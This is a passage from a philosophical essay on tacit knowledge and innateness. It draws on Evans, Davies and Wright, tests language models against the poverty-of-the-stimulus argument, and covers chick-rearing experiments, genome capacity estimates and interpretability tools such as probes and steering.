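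How a speaker revises her understanding also distinguishes tacit knowledge of the theory with 20 axioms from tacit knowledge of the one with 21. Suppose speakers began to combine a name with a predicate to deny that the predicate applies, so that *Fa* came to mean that John is *not* bald. A speaker with a separate state for the rule of combination could change that one state, perhaps after hearing a few examples, and would then reinterpret all 100 sentences. A speaker whose predicate states each include their own rule of combination would have to change ten states, and might for some time understand *F* in the new way and *G* in the old way.

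Thornton doubts that the appeal to revision settles the matter, because someone might invent a version of the nutrient story for revision too. For instance, a mechanism could copy any correction from one cell to the other nine in its line. The speaker would then revise her sentences in groups of ten although she stored them separately. But a mechanism that replaced "John" with "Jack" and left "bald" and "happy" alone would be a common cause that depended on what the cells contained, so such a speaker may not be a counterexample to Davies. Thornton's more general complaint is harder to answer. Davies needs the causes to carry information, not merely to have effects, and he has not fully explained what that requires.

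### Wright's doubts

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, accepts that facts about learning and loss would be highly significant, but asks why they should favour axioms about meaning. Someone could keep the list of 100 and add that a single neural state helps to cause the speaker's grasp of every sentence containing *a*. This addition predicts the same patterns of learning and loss without mentioning that *a* denotes John.

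The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if it has to yield the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about. Davies's test supports a more specific reply. When the speaker learns that *a* now stands for Jack, her understanding of ten sentences changes exactly as a change of reference requires. The shared neural state that Wright mentioned would explain why the ten change together, but not why they all come to be about Jack.

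Wright also noticed that Evans discussed a theory with 21 axioms but gave the speaker only 20 states. On Evans's definitions, someone with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands what happens when a name and a predicate are combined, so the rule of combination describes nothing further. Yet without that rule, the other 20 axioms do not yield the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans had not explained what it is for a speaker to embody all 21 axioms. Evans's account fits the 20-axiom theory, in which the rule is part of each predicate axiom.

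Evans's definitions are also circular. He defines tacit knowledge of names partly in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Evans accepted this. In ordinary life too, understanding a name is being able to understand sentences that contain it, provided one understands the other words. But Wright thinks that anyone who describes a disposition should be able to say what it leads someone to do and when, without relying on a second disposition that can only be explained by the first.

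Wright's own suggestion starts from how homing pigeons find their way home. A theorist could first write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction of flight. The theorist can work out by reasoning alone whether the program would work, but it takes biology to find out whether pigeons embody it. The explanation doesn't require pigeons to believe the program. A theory of meaning could explain a speaker in the same way. Evans's account requires inner states to match the axioms one to one, but this approach does not, so the 21st axiom no longer needs a disposition of its own. Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information. Allowing a looser match also brings back some of Quine's problem, because more theories will then fit the same brain.

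### Davies's test and the look-up table

In 1990 Davies turned the idea of a shared cause into a general test for whether a system tacitly knows a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It gives the right answer both to "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". Davies sets three conditions:

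- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here they are words about towers and cities.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several responses share a pattern in their meaning, they must also share a cause. In Davies's words, there must be "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that belong together must share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. Davies's "syntax" is not grammar. It means whatever features of an input determine its effects, as the shape of a key determines which lock it opens.

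The central condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity, which means that a single mechanism produces the related responses. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would give the same answers as one with a single mechanism for all of them, but it would have no tacit knowledge of where the tower is. Researchers could tell the two networks apart by intervening on them, since a single alteration should change every answer about the tower only if the answers share a mechanism.

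In the hundred-sentence language, an experimenter could change whatever makes a speaker take *Fa* to be about John, then count how many of the ten sentences with *a* the speaker now understands differently and how many of the other 90 the speaker understands as before. A speaker with one state for *a* would score 10 out of 10 on the first count, and a speaker with 100 separate states would score 1 out of 10. Both would score 90 out of 90 on the second. A system in between would have the rule only approximately.

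Schröder, in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's test puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A distributed network represents each thing as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. If the network has no single component for each rule, it fails the test, as does a look-up table such as Block's conversation machine. But a table gives no output for an input it doesn't contain, whereas a network that has learned to read English aloud may pronounce a made-up word sensibly, because what it learned from other words affects how it handles the new one.

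Schröder therefore proposes a modified idea of causal systematicity, in which one underlying basis can support several dispositions. This seems reasonable, because Davies introduced his condition to separate systems that treat similar cases alike for a common reason from systems that have merely memorised them, and a network that generalises well is not just memorising. But successful generalisation doesn't show *which* rule a network has learned. An image classifier that gets all its training pictures right might be identifying cats by their pointy ears or by their slitted pupils. A picture of a dog with slitted pupils could distinguish those two rules, but other rules would also fit the new result, so Quine's question would come up again.

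### Why Davies denied tacit knowledge to networks

Davies accepted that descriptions of a network's tacit knowledge could be approximately true, but he thought that distributed networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. In a traditional computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, but in a distributed network, context can change the pattern of activity for "coffee", so the pattern in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to every input about coffee, nothing guarantees that they all reach the same mechanism, and Davies thought strict causal systematicity required that guarantee.

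Many people who worked on neural networks at the time would have agreed. Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses Paul Smolensky's view, which Clark calls "Newtonian". On this view, a grammar's rules describe an idealised part of what a network does, much as Newton's laws describe the motion of slow, ordinary objects, but the network does not behave that way *because* it knows the rules, even tacitly. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the rules.

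### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that modern language models can meet Davies's conditions if one of them is relaxed. The argument bears on a wider dispute, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, between people who credit these models with human-like capacities and people who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching. "Shallow" could mean many things, but Davies's test turns part of the dispute into a question about causes inside the network.

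Semantic description is the easiest condition to meet. The inputs and outputs are words, which by convention refer to things. Davies never said exactly what having a meaning requires, and Budding does not add to his account. The condition only requires that someone can describe the inputs and outputs as standing for something. A model can therefore meet it even if its words, like the numerals on a pocket calculator, have meaning only for the people who read them.

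Davies's condition of syntactic structure requires inputs with similar meanings to share an identical property. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings have nearby positions. Budding proposes loosening Davies's condition so that inputs with similar meanings only have to be close together in this space, because the model will tend to process nearby inputs similarly.

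A made-up example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this could work. Suppose two sentences about the Eiffel Tower produce the patterns (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4), and one about the Brandenburg Gate produces (0.1, 0.9). A mechanism that responds whenever the first number is above 0.5 responds to both sentences about the tower, even though their patterns differ, but not to the one about the gate.

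In this example, both Eiffel Tower patterns have a first number above 0.5, and that shared property determines what happens next. So Budding may be conceding less than it seems. Davies requires a feature that reliably sends the right inputs to the right mechanism, and being in a certain region of the space could be such a feature. His coffee example also fits a language model only in its later layers. At the first layer, the model looks up the same list of numbers for a given piece of a word wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust that list to the context. Paraphrases with few words in common are harder cases, because the model has to bring them together during processing.

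That leaves causal systematicity, which depends on evidence about particular models. Budding relies on experiments in which researchers altered a single fact in GPT-J, an early language model, and found that its answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. A shared cause would produce roughly this pattern, though some edits did not change the answers to paraphrases, and some changed answers about other facts. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and suggests that the common causes may overlap or extend over several layers.

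If so, a model could be systematic about some subjects and not others. Davies's test allows for this, because it applies to a particular pattern of responses. A model might use one mechanism for everything it outputs about the Eiffel Tower and separate memories for what it outputs about some obscure village. There would then be no general answer to whether language models have tacit knowledge, just as Kate's knowing one date doesn't show how well she knows the rest of history. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect that newer models acquire tacit knowledge too, since they perform better. Better performance is weak support for that, because Davies introduced his test to distinguish between systems that perform equally well.

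### Between a stored rule and a tendency

Tacit knowledge is an alternative to a mere tendency to respond, because two speakers of Evans's language could give the same answer about every sentence while the causes of their answers differed. A dispositionalist could reply that the speakers' dispositions also differ, since one is disposed to revise ten sentences at once and the other is not. Schwitzgebel already counts some tendencies to respond to evidence as part of a belief. But a list of tendencies, however long, does not explain why they go together, while a shared cause does. Evans called his states dispositions, so the disagreement is partly about the word. The important question is whether describing a speaker's dispositions also requires explaining how their causes fit together.

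Tacit knowledge is harder to separate from inscription. A speaker's state for *a* stands for John, the rest of the system uses it that way, and changing it changes ten sentences to match. In these respects the state is very like a hole in a player piano's roll. Budding sees a similar difficulty in that a rule can be tacit in one sense, because an observer needs special tools and much work to find it. But if the observer can eventually state the rule, it was in another sense explicit all along. On that stricter view, knowledge would be tacit only if nobody could describe the responsible structure in terms of meaning, even in principle. Much of what researchers hope to find in language models would then not be tacit.

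The rule of combination is the clearest case of something between stored knowledge and a disposition. In a speaker with 20 states, no separate state stands for the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to what its name denotes. She follows the rule because of how her other states work together, much as a player piano plays its notes in order without a hole in the roll for that instruction. Every system that uses stored content must have some rules of this kind. If it stored all of them as sentences, it would need a further rule for applying those sentences, then another for applying that one, and so on. So even a thorough representationalist should accept that people follow some rules they don't internally represent.

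Moral grammar may be another case. Davies's test suggests how to begin answering De Rosa's question of why anyone should describe its hidden rules as being *about* something. Someone might condemn Ned for using a man's death as a means, then hear a good argument and come to accept what he did. If her judgements then changed in all the other cases where a death is a means, but not in cases where it is a side effect, that would be evidence of a shared cause that tracks the distinction. If she changed her mind only about trolleys and loops, she might have nothing more general than a reaction to that kind of story. Either result would leave open whether she was born with the rule or learned it.

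### Whether it deserves to be called knowledge

Evans thought that tacit knowledge was very different from ordinary belief. A rat that has been ill after eating a poisonous food will avoid that food in future. If the rat can be said to believe that the food is poisonous, the only effect of this "belief" is to keep it away from the food. A person who believes the same thing can warn her family, poison an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Evans held that a belief must be available for many different projects. Tacit knowledge of an axiom serves only one, understanding and producing sentences, and it does not combine with a speaker's other beliefs to give her new ones.

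John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright answers that a person who knows the plot can still use it differently if her aims change, by recounting it, lying about it or keeping quiet to avoid spoiling it for a friend. Wright can think of no desire that would lead a speaker to use her tacit knowledge that *a* denotes John in some other way. This seems right about the axioms but not about whole sentences, since a speaker who understands *Fa* can use it to tell the truth about John or to insult him.

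The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended calling a speaker's grasp of grammar "knowledge" by comparing it with unconscious motives. Patients in psychoanalysis sometimes recognise a motive as their own once someone describes it to them. Nagel thought that speakers often recognise a well-stated rule of grammar in the same way, as something they knew all along. Socrates similarly expected the boy in the *Meno* to recognise the answer, the diagonal, as his own opinion. Stich doubts that this works for most of the rules linguists propose, because they are too technical for an ordinary speaker to recognise. Thornton makes the same point about theories of meaning, which rarely make anyone exclaim "Yes of course".

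Thornton concludes that this kind of tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge". The tests of learning, loss and revision narrow down which theory describes a speaker's inner causes, but they don't show that she grasps the theory, has any reason to accept it or even has the concepts it uses. Thornton's conclusion is persuasive if knowing something requires being able to reason with it. Some philosophers prefer to call mastery of a language knowledge of *how* to do something, like knowing how to swim. That would let us call it knowledge without crediting the speaker with any hidden statements. This view suits the rule of combination well, but it doesn't help to decide between 20 axioms and 100, because both kinds of speaker know how to use the language equally well.

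Some critics have a different reason to reject the word "knowledge" for language models. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that a proposal to credit language models with a practical kind of knowledge, and perhaps also knowledge of the world, treats these systems as agents when they are only models. Budding leaves open whether the states that meet Davies's conditions are knowledge in any stronger sense, and keeps the term partly because other researchers already use it.

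Others use "tacit knowledge" for something different. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that small groups of experts build up in conversation, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. Their claim is about what gets into a model's training, so it could be true even if models met all of Davies's conditions for the facts they have learned.

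A model's facts may in one way be closer to ordinary knowledge than the axioms Evans had in mind. After researchers altered a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it could also output that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The altered fact had combined with other information about Berlin, whereas on Evans's account an axiom about what *a* denotes never combines with anything outside language. By Evans's standard, the altered fact would be less like the rat's aversion and more like a belief, so "tacit" would be a more doubtful description of it than "knowledge".

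## Whether behaviour can show that knowledge is innate

Universal grammar is Chomsky's name for the inborn principles of grammar that he attributed to children. On his view, every human language follows these principles, so a child born with them never has to consider the countless rules that no language uses. The main argument for universal grammar, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know more about their language than the speech around them could have taught them. This argument applies Chomsky's comparison of what goes in with what comes out, and the evidence for it is mostly behavioural.

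### The premises of the argument

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "did", to the front. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?" A child who hears only short questions like this could infer either that she should move the first auxiliary in the sentence or that she should move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires her to divide the sentence into clauses. The two rules give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave". The first produces "Did the man who read the book will leave?", and the second produces "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

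*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument as a chain of steps, which can be condensed slightly into three premises. A different kind of evidence bears on each premise.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Children reliably arrive at the right rule | Experiments with children |
| The speech they hear also fits other rules | Counts of the deciding sentences in recorded speech |
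| A learner with only general ways of learning could not reliably pick the right rule from that speech | Other learners, such as language models, trained on similar material |

The conclusion is that children have inborn biases that are specific to language.

In a 1987 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, children aged about three to four and a half formed questions of this kind correctly 38% of the time, and children aged four and a half to six did so 80% of the time. This improvement with age could come from learning or from an inborn schedule of the kind Carruthers described.

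An earlier count put the deciding questions at less than 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children. But if a child hears 5 million words a year in sentences of five words each, she hears a million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 1,000. Nativists therefore need the real figure to be well below 0.1%, or need a reason to think that children can't use the examples they hear.

For other rules, there may be no deciding examples. Speakers can shorten "When do you want to laugh?" to "When do you wanna laugh?", but they do not shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?" Nobody tells children this, and a child who never hears the second shortened sentence can't be sure whether it is wrong or just uncommon.

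### Removing the evidence

Researchers can choose every sentence a language model trains on, but they can't control what a child hears for five years. In an ablation experiment, they delete the sentences supposedly needed to learn a rule, train a model on the rest, and test whether it learns the rule anyway.

Yang and colleagues assembled collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of them transcribed speech, to match estimates of what children hear by the age of five. They removed the sentences that directly support the right rules and trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, on the rest. They tested each model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one, where guessing would score 50%.

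| What the model has to reject | 10 million words, evidence removed | 50 million words, evidence removed | 100 million words, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Reflexives: "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Islands: "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

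"Islands" are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, such as the phrase "after seeing" in the table's example.

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalise without direct evidence, because all the scores with that evidence removed are significantly above chance. The support is weak for questions, the classic example, because the models barely beat guessing and did not improve with more text. Yang and colleagues also trained a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it. This model cannot represent a clause, yet after 10 million words it scored 60.7% on questions, compared with the transformer's 55.7%. The transformer's score is therefore no evidence that it had learned to find the main clause.

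The result for reflexives is more impressive. The simple model stayed below 50%, while the transformer reached 65.1% without seeing a sentence that directly showed the rule. With the deleted sentences restored at their natural rate, the transformer scored 62.1%. So for these learners, the sentences that nativists and empiricists have been counting made little difference.

On the same pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% for every type, but it learned from far more words than any child hears. The small models still lag behind children. They reached 73.1% on reflexives after 100 million words, while children in an earlier study went from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% soon after turning six. The comparison is rough, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out.

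Yang and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving models biases at the start. They trained some on strings of nested brackets before any English, pushed the attention of others to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made others give more weight to nearby words early in training, as a child with a short memory might. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with these four constructions. Children's efficiency probably does not come from just one of these biases as the researchers built them.

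Learning a construction's form is also different from learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) examines sentences such as "He can't boil an egg, let alone cook dinner", in which the second task has to be harder than the first. In one condition, the researchers removed the 2,312 sentences containing "let alone" or three similar expressions from a training set. Their models, trained on about as much text as a person encounters, generalised to the construction's form but showed no sensitivity to the difference in difficulty it conveys.

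### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition that tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At that rate, they hear 10 million words in roughly their first two to five years, and somewhat fewer than 100 million by the age of twelve.

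The first competition, held in 2023, used a broad test of English grammar that, like the test above, consists of pairs of sentences. The winning design scored 80% after training on 10 million words and 85% after 100 million. Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%, and the best entry came within about 3% of human performance. So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of what this test measures.

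However, it may need to read the same words many times. The winners went through the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for a total of over 20 billion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need nearly 3,000 years to hear that many. The organisers later limited entrants to about ten passes through the material. Some models trained on up to 100 million words still did about as well on the grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The limit makes the comparison with children much fairer, though few children hear every sentence ten times.

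These scores are averages over many points of grammar, most of which nobody thinks are hard to learn from ordinary speech, so a model can have a high average and still do badly on the questions that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about. Most of the results are also for English. In *BabyLM Turns 4*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a multilingual competition, which could show whether the same methods work for languages with very different grammars.

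### What a successful model proves

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, quotes a version of the argument for innate knowledge in which children who learned from data alone "can never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence". A single model that learns a rule without the supposedly crucial evidence would refute this as a general claim about learners, but it would not show that children learn the rule that way.

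A text-only model's failure to learn something is also limited evidence that the knowledge is innate, because children learn from more than text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* describes a network that researchers trained on video from a camera worn by one child and recordings of the speech around that child. The network learned to match words to pictures of objects about as well as a leading system trained on far more data. A text-only model may therefore fail because it lacks information that every sighted child has. But a child has to work out which of the many things in view a speaker is talking about, so more information can also make the task harder.

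The test sentences cause another difficulty. Hao points out that "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is a mistake that a learner might make if it formed questions by moving words. Most language models instead predict the next word, and the wrong sentence can be recognised as an odd sequence of words without any knowledge of clauses. This may be why the model that uses only the four previous words could beat chance.

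Even perfect scores would not show that a model has the same grammar as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the nativist argument concerns the rules people know, not just the sentences they produce. A model and a child could agree about every sentence while following different rules, which is the problem of Quine's two Danish schools again.

A model's success counts against inborn linguistic biases only if the model has none of its own. Its weights start out random, but its architecture, the way its parts are connected, is not random. Transformers use attention, which lets the network combine information from words that are far apart. This helps with language because a verb may have to agree with a subject ten words earlier. Hao adds that even random weights may help, because a larger network is more likely to contain, by luck, some part that is already suited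 to language.

Researchers can look for such a bias by training the same kind of network on many different sets of data and checking whether it tends to learn the same sort of rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 2020 in which several kinds of network showed no preference for rules based on clauses and phrases. This makes their successes stronger evidence for empiricism, but it does not show that every later design also lacks the bias.

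Researchers can also give a model a bias deliberately. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a transformer on artificial structures before any real language made it favour some patterns more typical of natural languages. Whether this bias is innate depends on the starting point chosen, because the network acquired it through training, but before it saw any English.

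A learner can have a bias without having a stored principle. Attention, for example, makes some patterns easier to learn than others but stores no statement about grammar. So even if experiments one day showed that children need an inborn bias to learn English questions, that would not show that children are born with a rule about clauses.

### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

If universal grammar guides children towards certain languages, it should make others hard or impossible for them to learn. Linguists call these impossible languages. One example is a version of English that puts a marker three words after every verb, a rule that depends on counting words. Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that we can therefore learn little about people from the models.

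In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English and on several scrambled versions of it, and found that it learned ordinary English best. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla repeated the experiment with nine languages and six alterations. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but swapping the first and third words of each sentence did so for only two.

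In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the perplexity of models of different sizes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Reordering sentences by a fixed scheme raised perplexity by 58% in GPT-2, 37% in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and 17% in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Most of the other fixed alterations changed the largest model's perplexity by less than 3%. Random reordering, which leaves no scheme to learn, was the only alteration that did not get easier with size.

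These results support Chomsky's claim about models, but the larger models had already learned ordinary language before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered versions. A person who knows English can learn to read it backwards with some practice, but this doesn't show that a baby could learn backwards English as a first language. The experiment would give stronger evidence if the large models had started from random weights.

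When a model does learn an altered language less easily, it is also unclear what to conclude. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the harder languages are just more complex or more random, which would make them hard for any learner. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by building pairs of artificial languages from the same pieces, so that both were equally unpredictable overall. In one language the symbols that helped to predict each other were close together, and in the other they were up to nine places apart.

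GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it took longer when related symbols were further apart. A model that fills in blanks, instead of predicting one token after another, learned the languages equally easily whether related symbols were close together or far apart. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the preference for nearby words may come from having to predict in order, which people also do when they listen. If so, the preference is general and happens to suit language. Architecture seems to matter in other experiments too. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that GPT-2 had trouble with reversed English while an older type of network had very little, though they trained each model only once.

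People may be less limited than the term "impossible" suggests. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence for an inborn limit, because different brain regions were active for possible and impossible rules. Both descriptions can be right, in which case the brain scans showed a difference that accuracy and speed did not. The learners were also past infancy, so they may have solved the impossible rules as a puzzle.

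The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for people who use models to argue against nativism. They want models to find impossible languages hard, because that would make models more like people, but they also need models to lack the biases that nativists attribute to people. They can resolve this by showing that the models' bias is not specific to language, as seems true of the preference for nearby words. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* takes this position and concludes that models are evidence against narrow, absolute linguistic biases but not against innate biases in general. This conclusion seems to me too strong for the classic question rule, on which models trained on child-sized amounts of data still fail, but fair for the other constructions.

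### Raising chicks in a controlled world

Researchers can control an animal's experience much more fully than a child's. Newly hatched chicks suit this work because they can see and walk within hours, and because they imprint. An imprinted chick is attached to a conspicuous object it saw early in life and tries to stay near it, so an experimenter can find out what the chick recognises by watching where it goes, without training it first.

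In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. Some displays traced the joints of a walking hen, and others moved in ways that no animal does. The chicks tended to approach the points that moved like an animal. They had never seen anything move, so they cannot have learned this preference by sight. But they were just as willing to approach points that traced a walking cat. A simple bias towards anything that moves like a vertebrate explains this result better than innate knowledge about mothers, which would presumably exclude cats. The bias would normally be enough to lead a chick to its mother, since she is usually the first such animal it sees.

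Justin Wood, an American psychologist, tested a more complex ability in 2013. He raised chicks in chambers where the only objects they could see were on screens. For the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, while another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the object from the first week, even when it looked very different from the new angle.

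A 2016 experiment by Justin and Samantha Wood makes it less likely that chicks are born knowing that an object stays the same when it turns. They varied how fast an object turned in front of chicks during their first week. Chicks that had watched it turn slowly recognised it from new angles, but chicks that had watched it turn quickly did not. The faster it had turned, the less they generalised. A nativist could reply that the fast object failed to trigger the innate knowledge, but a trigger would more naturally work or fail than produce results that vary by degrees with speed. It seems more likely that chicks are born with a way of learning that links images that follow one another smoothly.

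In 2023 Lalit Pandey and the Woods trained transformers on simulated views from inside the chicks' chambers, and the networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. As with grammar, this shows that the views contain enough information for some learner, but not that a chick's brain uses them in the same way.

The best candidate for an innate principle comes from an experiment that Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara published in 2011. They raised each chick with one small object and let it watch the object disappear behind screens. They then offered the chick two screens, one of which was too low, too narrow or lying too flat to have hidden the object. The chicks chose the other screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object, so they had not learned from handling it how much room it takes up.

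A chick might make this choice because it has a stored principle that solid objects take up space. Or its visual system might keep track of a hidden object's size and direct the chick towards places where something that size could be, without storing any general principle. Either would produce the same choices. Chicks' success with height, width and slant suggests a common cause, but three separate tendencies could also explain it. To apply Davies's test, a researcher would have to alter the cause of one of these choices and see whether the others changed to match. Controlled rearing alone can't do this, because it changes the animal's experience rather than the mechanism that produces its choices.

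Controlling what an animal sees doesn't control everything it experiences. Mallard ducklings prefer the call of a mallard mother even if they have never heard one, but this seemingly innate preference depends partly on hearing their own calls, which they begin to make inside the egg. In experiments that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb silenced ducklings before they hatched and kept them from hearing others. These ducklings did not reliably prefer a mallard's call to a chicken's. A duckling's own voice does not sound like its mother's, so it supplies little of the content of the preference, but the preference does not develop normally without it.

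### How much a genome can specify

If neither a chick nor a child learns something, the information for it has to come mostly from the genes, and there is a limit to how much they can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. To name one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits. A list that named the target of every synapse would therefore need

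10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the capacity of the human genome with the length of a list of the brain's connections. The result does not depend much on the exact figures. Even if each synapse's target had to be one of 10,000 nearby neurons, naming it would take about 13 bits, and the full list would be more than 200,000 times too long for the genome. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and it does not use all its base pairs efficiently. So human genes cannot contain an arbitrary wiring list for the brain. The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* could hold such a list. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and naming a target for each synapse takes some 58,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million.

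A brain's wiring could still follow compact rules. A rule such as "connect each cell to the cell in the corresponding position in the next layer" can specify millions of connections in a few words. Zador, Alexei Koulakov and colleagues use the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what genes can pass on, and they have built artificial networks with a similar limit. They give each unit in a large network a short label. A much smaller network takes the labels of any two units and computes the weight of the connection between them. Training adjusts the small network until the large one it generates performs well.

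Suppose two layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them. If each unit's label has 10 digits, a small network with 20 inputs, 30 units in the middle and one output has 20 × 30 + 30 = 630 weights. Together with the labels, those 630 weights determine the million connection weights between the layers. In a 2024 paper, Koulakov and colleagues reported that they could compress several standard networks by orders of magnitude in this way. Some of the generated networks could recognise images almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own.

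With only 630 adjustable numbers, the small network cannot produce every possible set of a million weights, so it cannot encode a skill that depends on a million unrelated details. A brain wired by such a process would have to learn that kind of detail or do without it. This constrains nativism, because nobody could be born with anything like an adult's vocabulary and memories wired in connection by connection.

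The genome's capacity hardly limits universal grammar. The invented 10,000-bit grammar used earlier to illustrate triggers would take up one part in 600,000 of that capacity. There would be room even for a grammar that had to be unique to humans, since human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single base pairs, though most of those differences probably don't affect the brain. The genes would also have to specify how to build a circuit that uses the grammar, which might take far more information than the grammar itself.

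The estimate fits an inscribed principle and a biased way of responding equally well, because either could be short. Koulakov and colleagues' networks do show that a system can start with a skill that nothing in its "genome" describes. The small network contains a rule for setting the large network's weights, and no part of that rule describes the images the large network can recognise. Whether the large network then represents anything about those images depends on its own activations and what they do.

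## Whether looking inside can show that a fact is stored

A model's answers alone rarely show how it holds a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, rely mostly on four tools. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What researchers do | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
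| Probe | Train a small classifier to read a property off the activations | Information about the property is there | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering | Add a chosen direction to the activations | Later layers respond to that direction | Whether the model normally relies on it |
| Removal | Switch off or freeze a component | The response depends on that component | Whether the component holds the content or does a more general job |
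| Editing | Rewrite some of the weights | The network can use new content put there | Whether the old content was in the same place |

A probe can find information that the model never uses. A mechanic can use the wear on a car's tyres to estimate how far the car has travelled, but no part of the car uses that wear to work out the mileage. Like any classifier, a probe can also pick up the wrong property. Budding cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set.

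The simplest probes are linear. If h is the list of activations and w is a list of numbers that the probe has learned, then

P(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

turns any number into a probability. The list w also defines a direction in the space of possible activations. To steer the model, researchers add some amount α of a direction like this one:

h_new = h + αw.

Herrmann and Levinstein mention work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network only on lists of Othello moves and used a probe to read the state of the board from its activations. They then changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This is much better evidence that the network stores the state of the board than the probe's accuracy is, because the output changed as a change to the board required.

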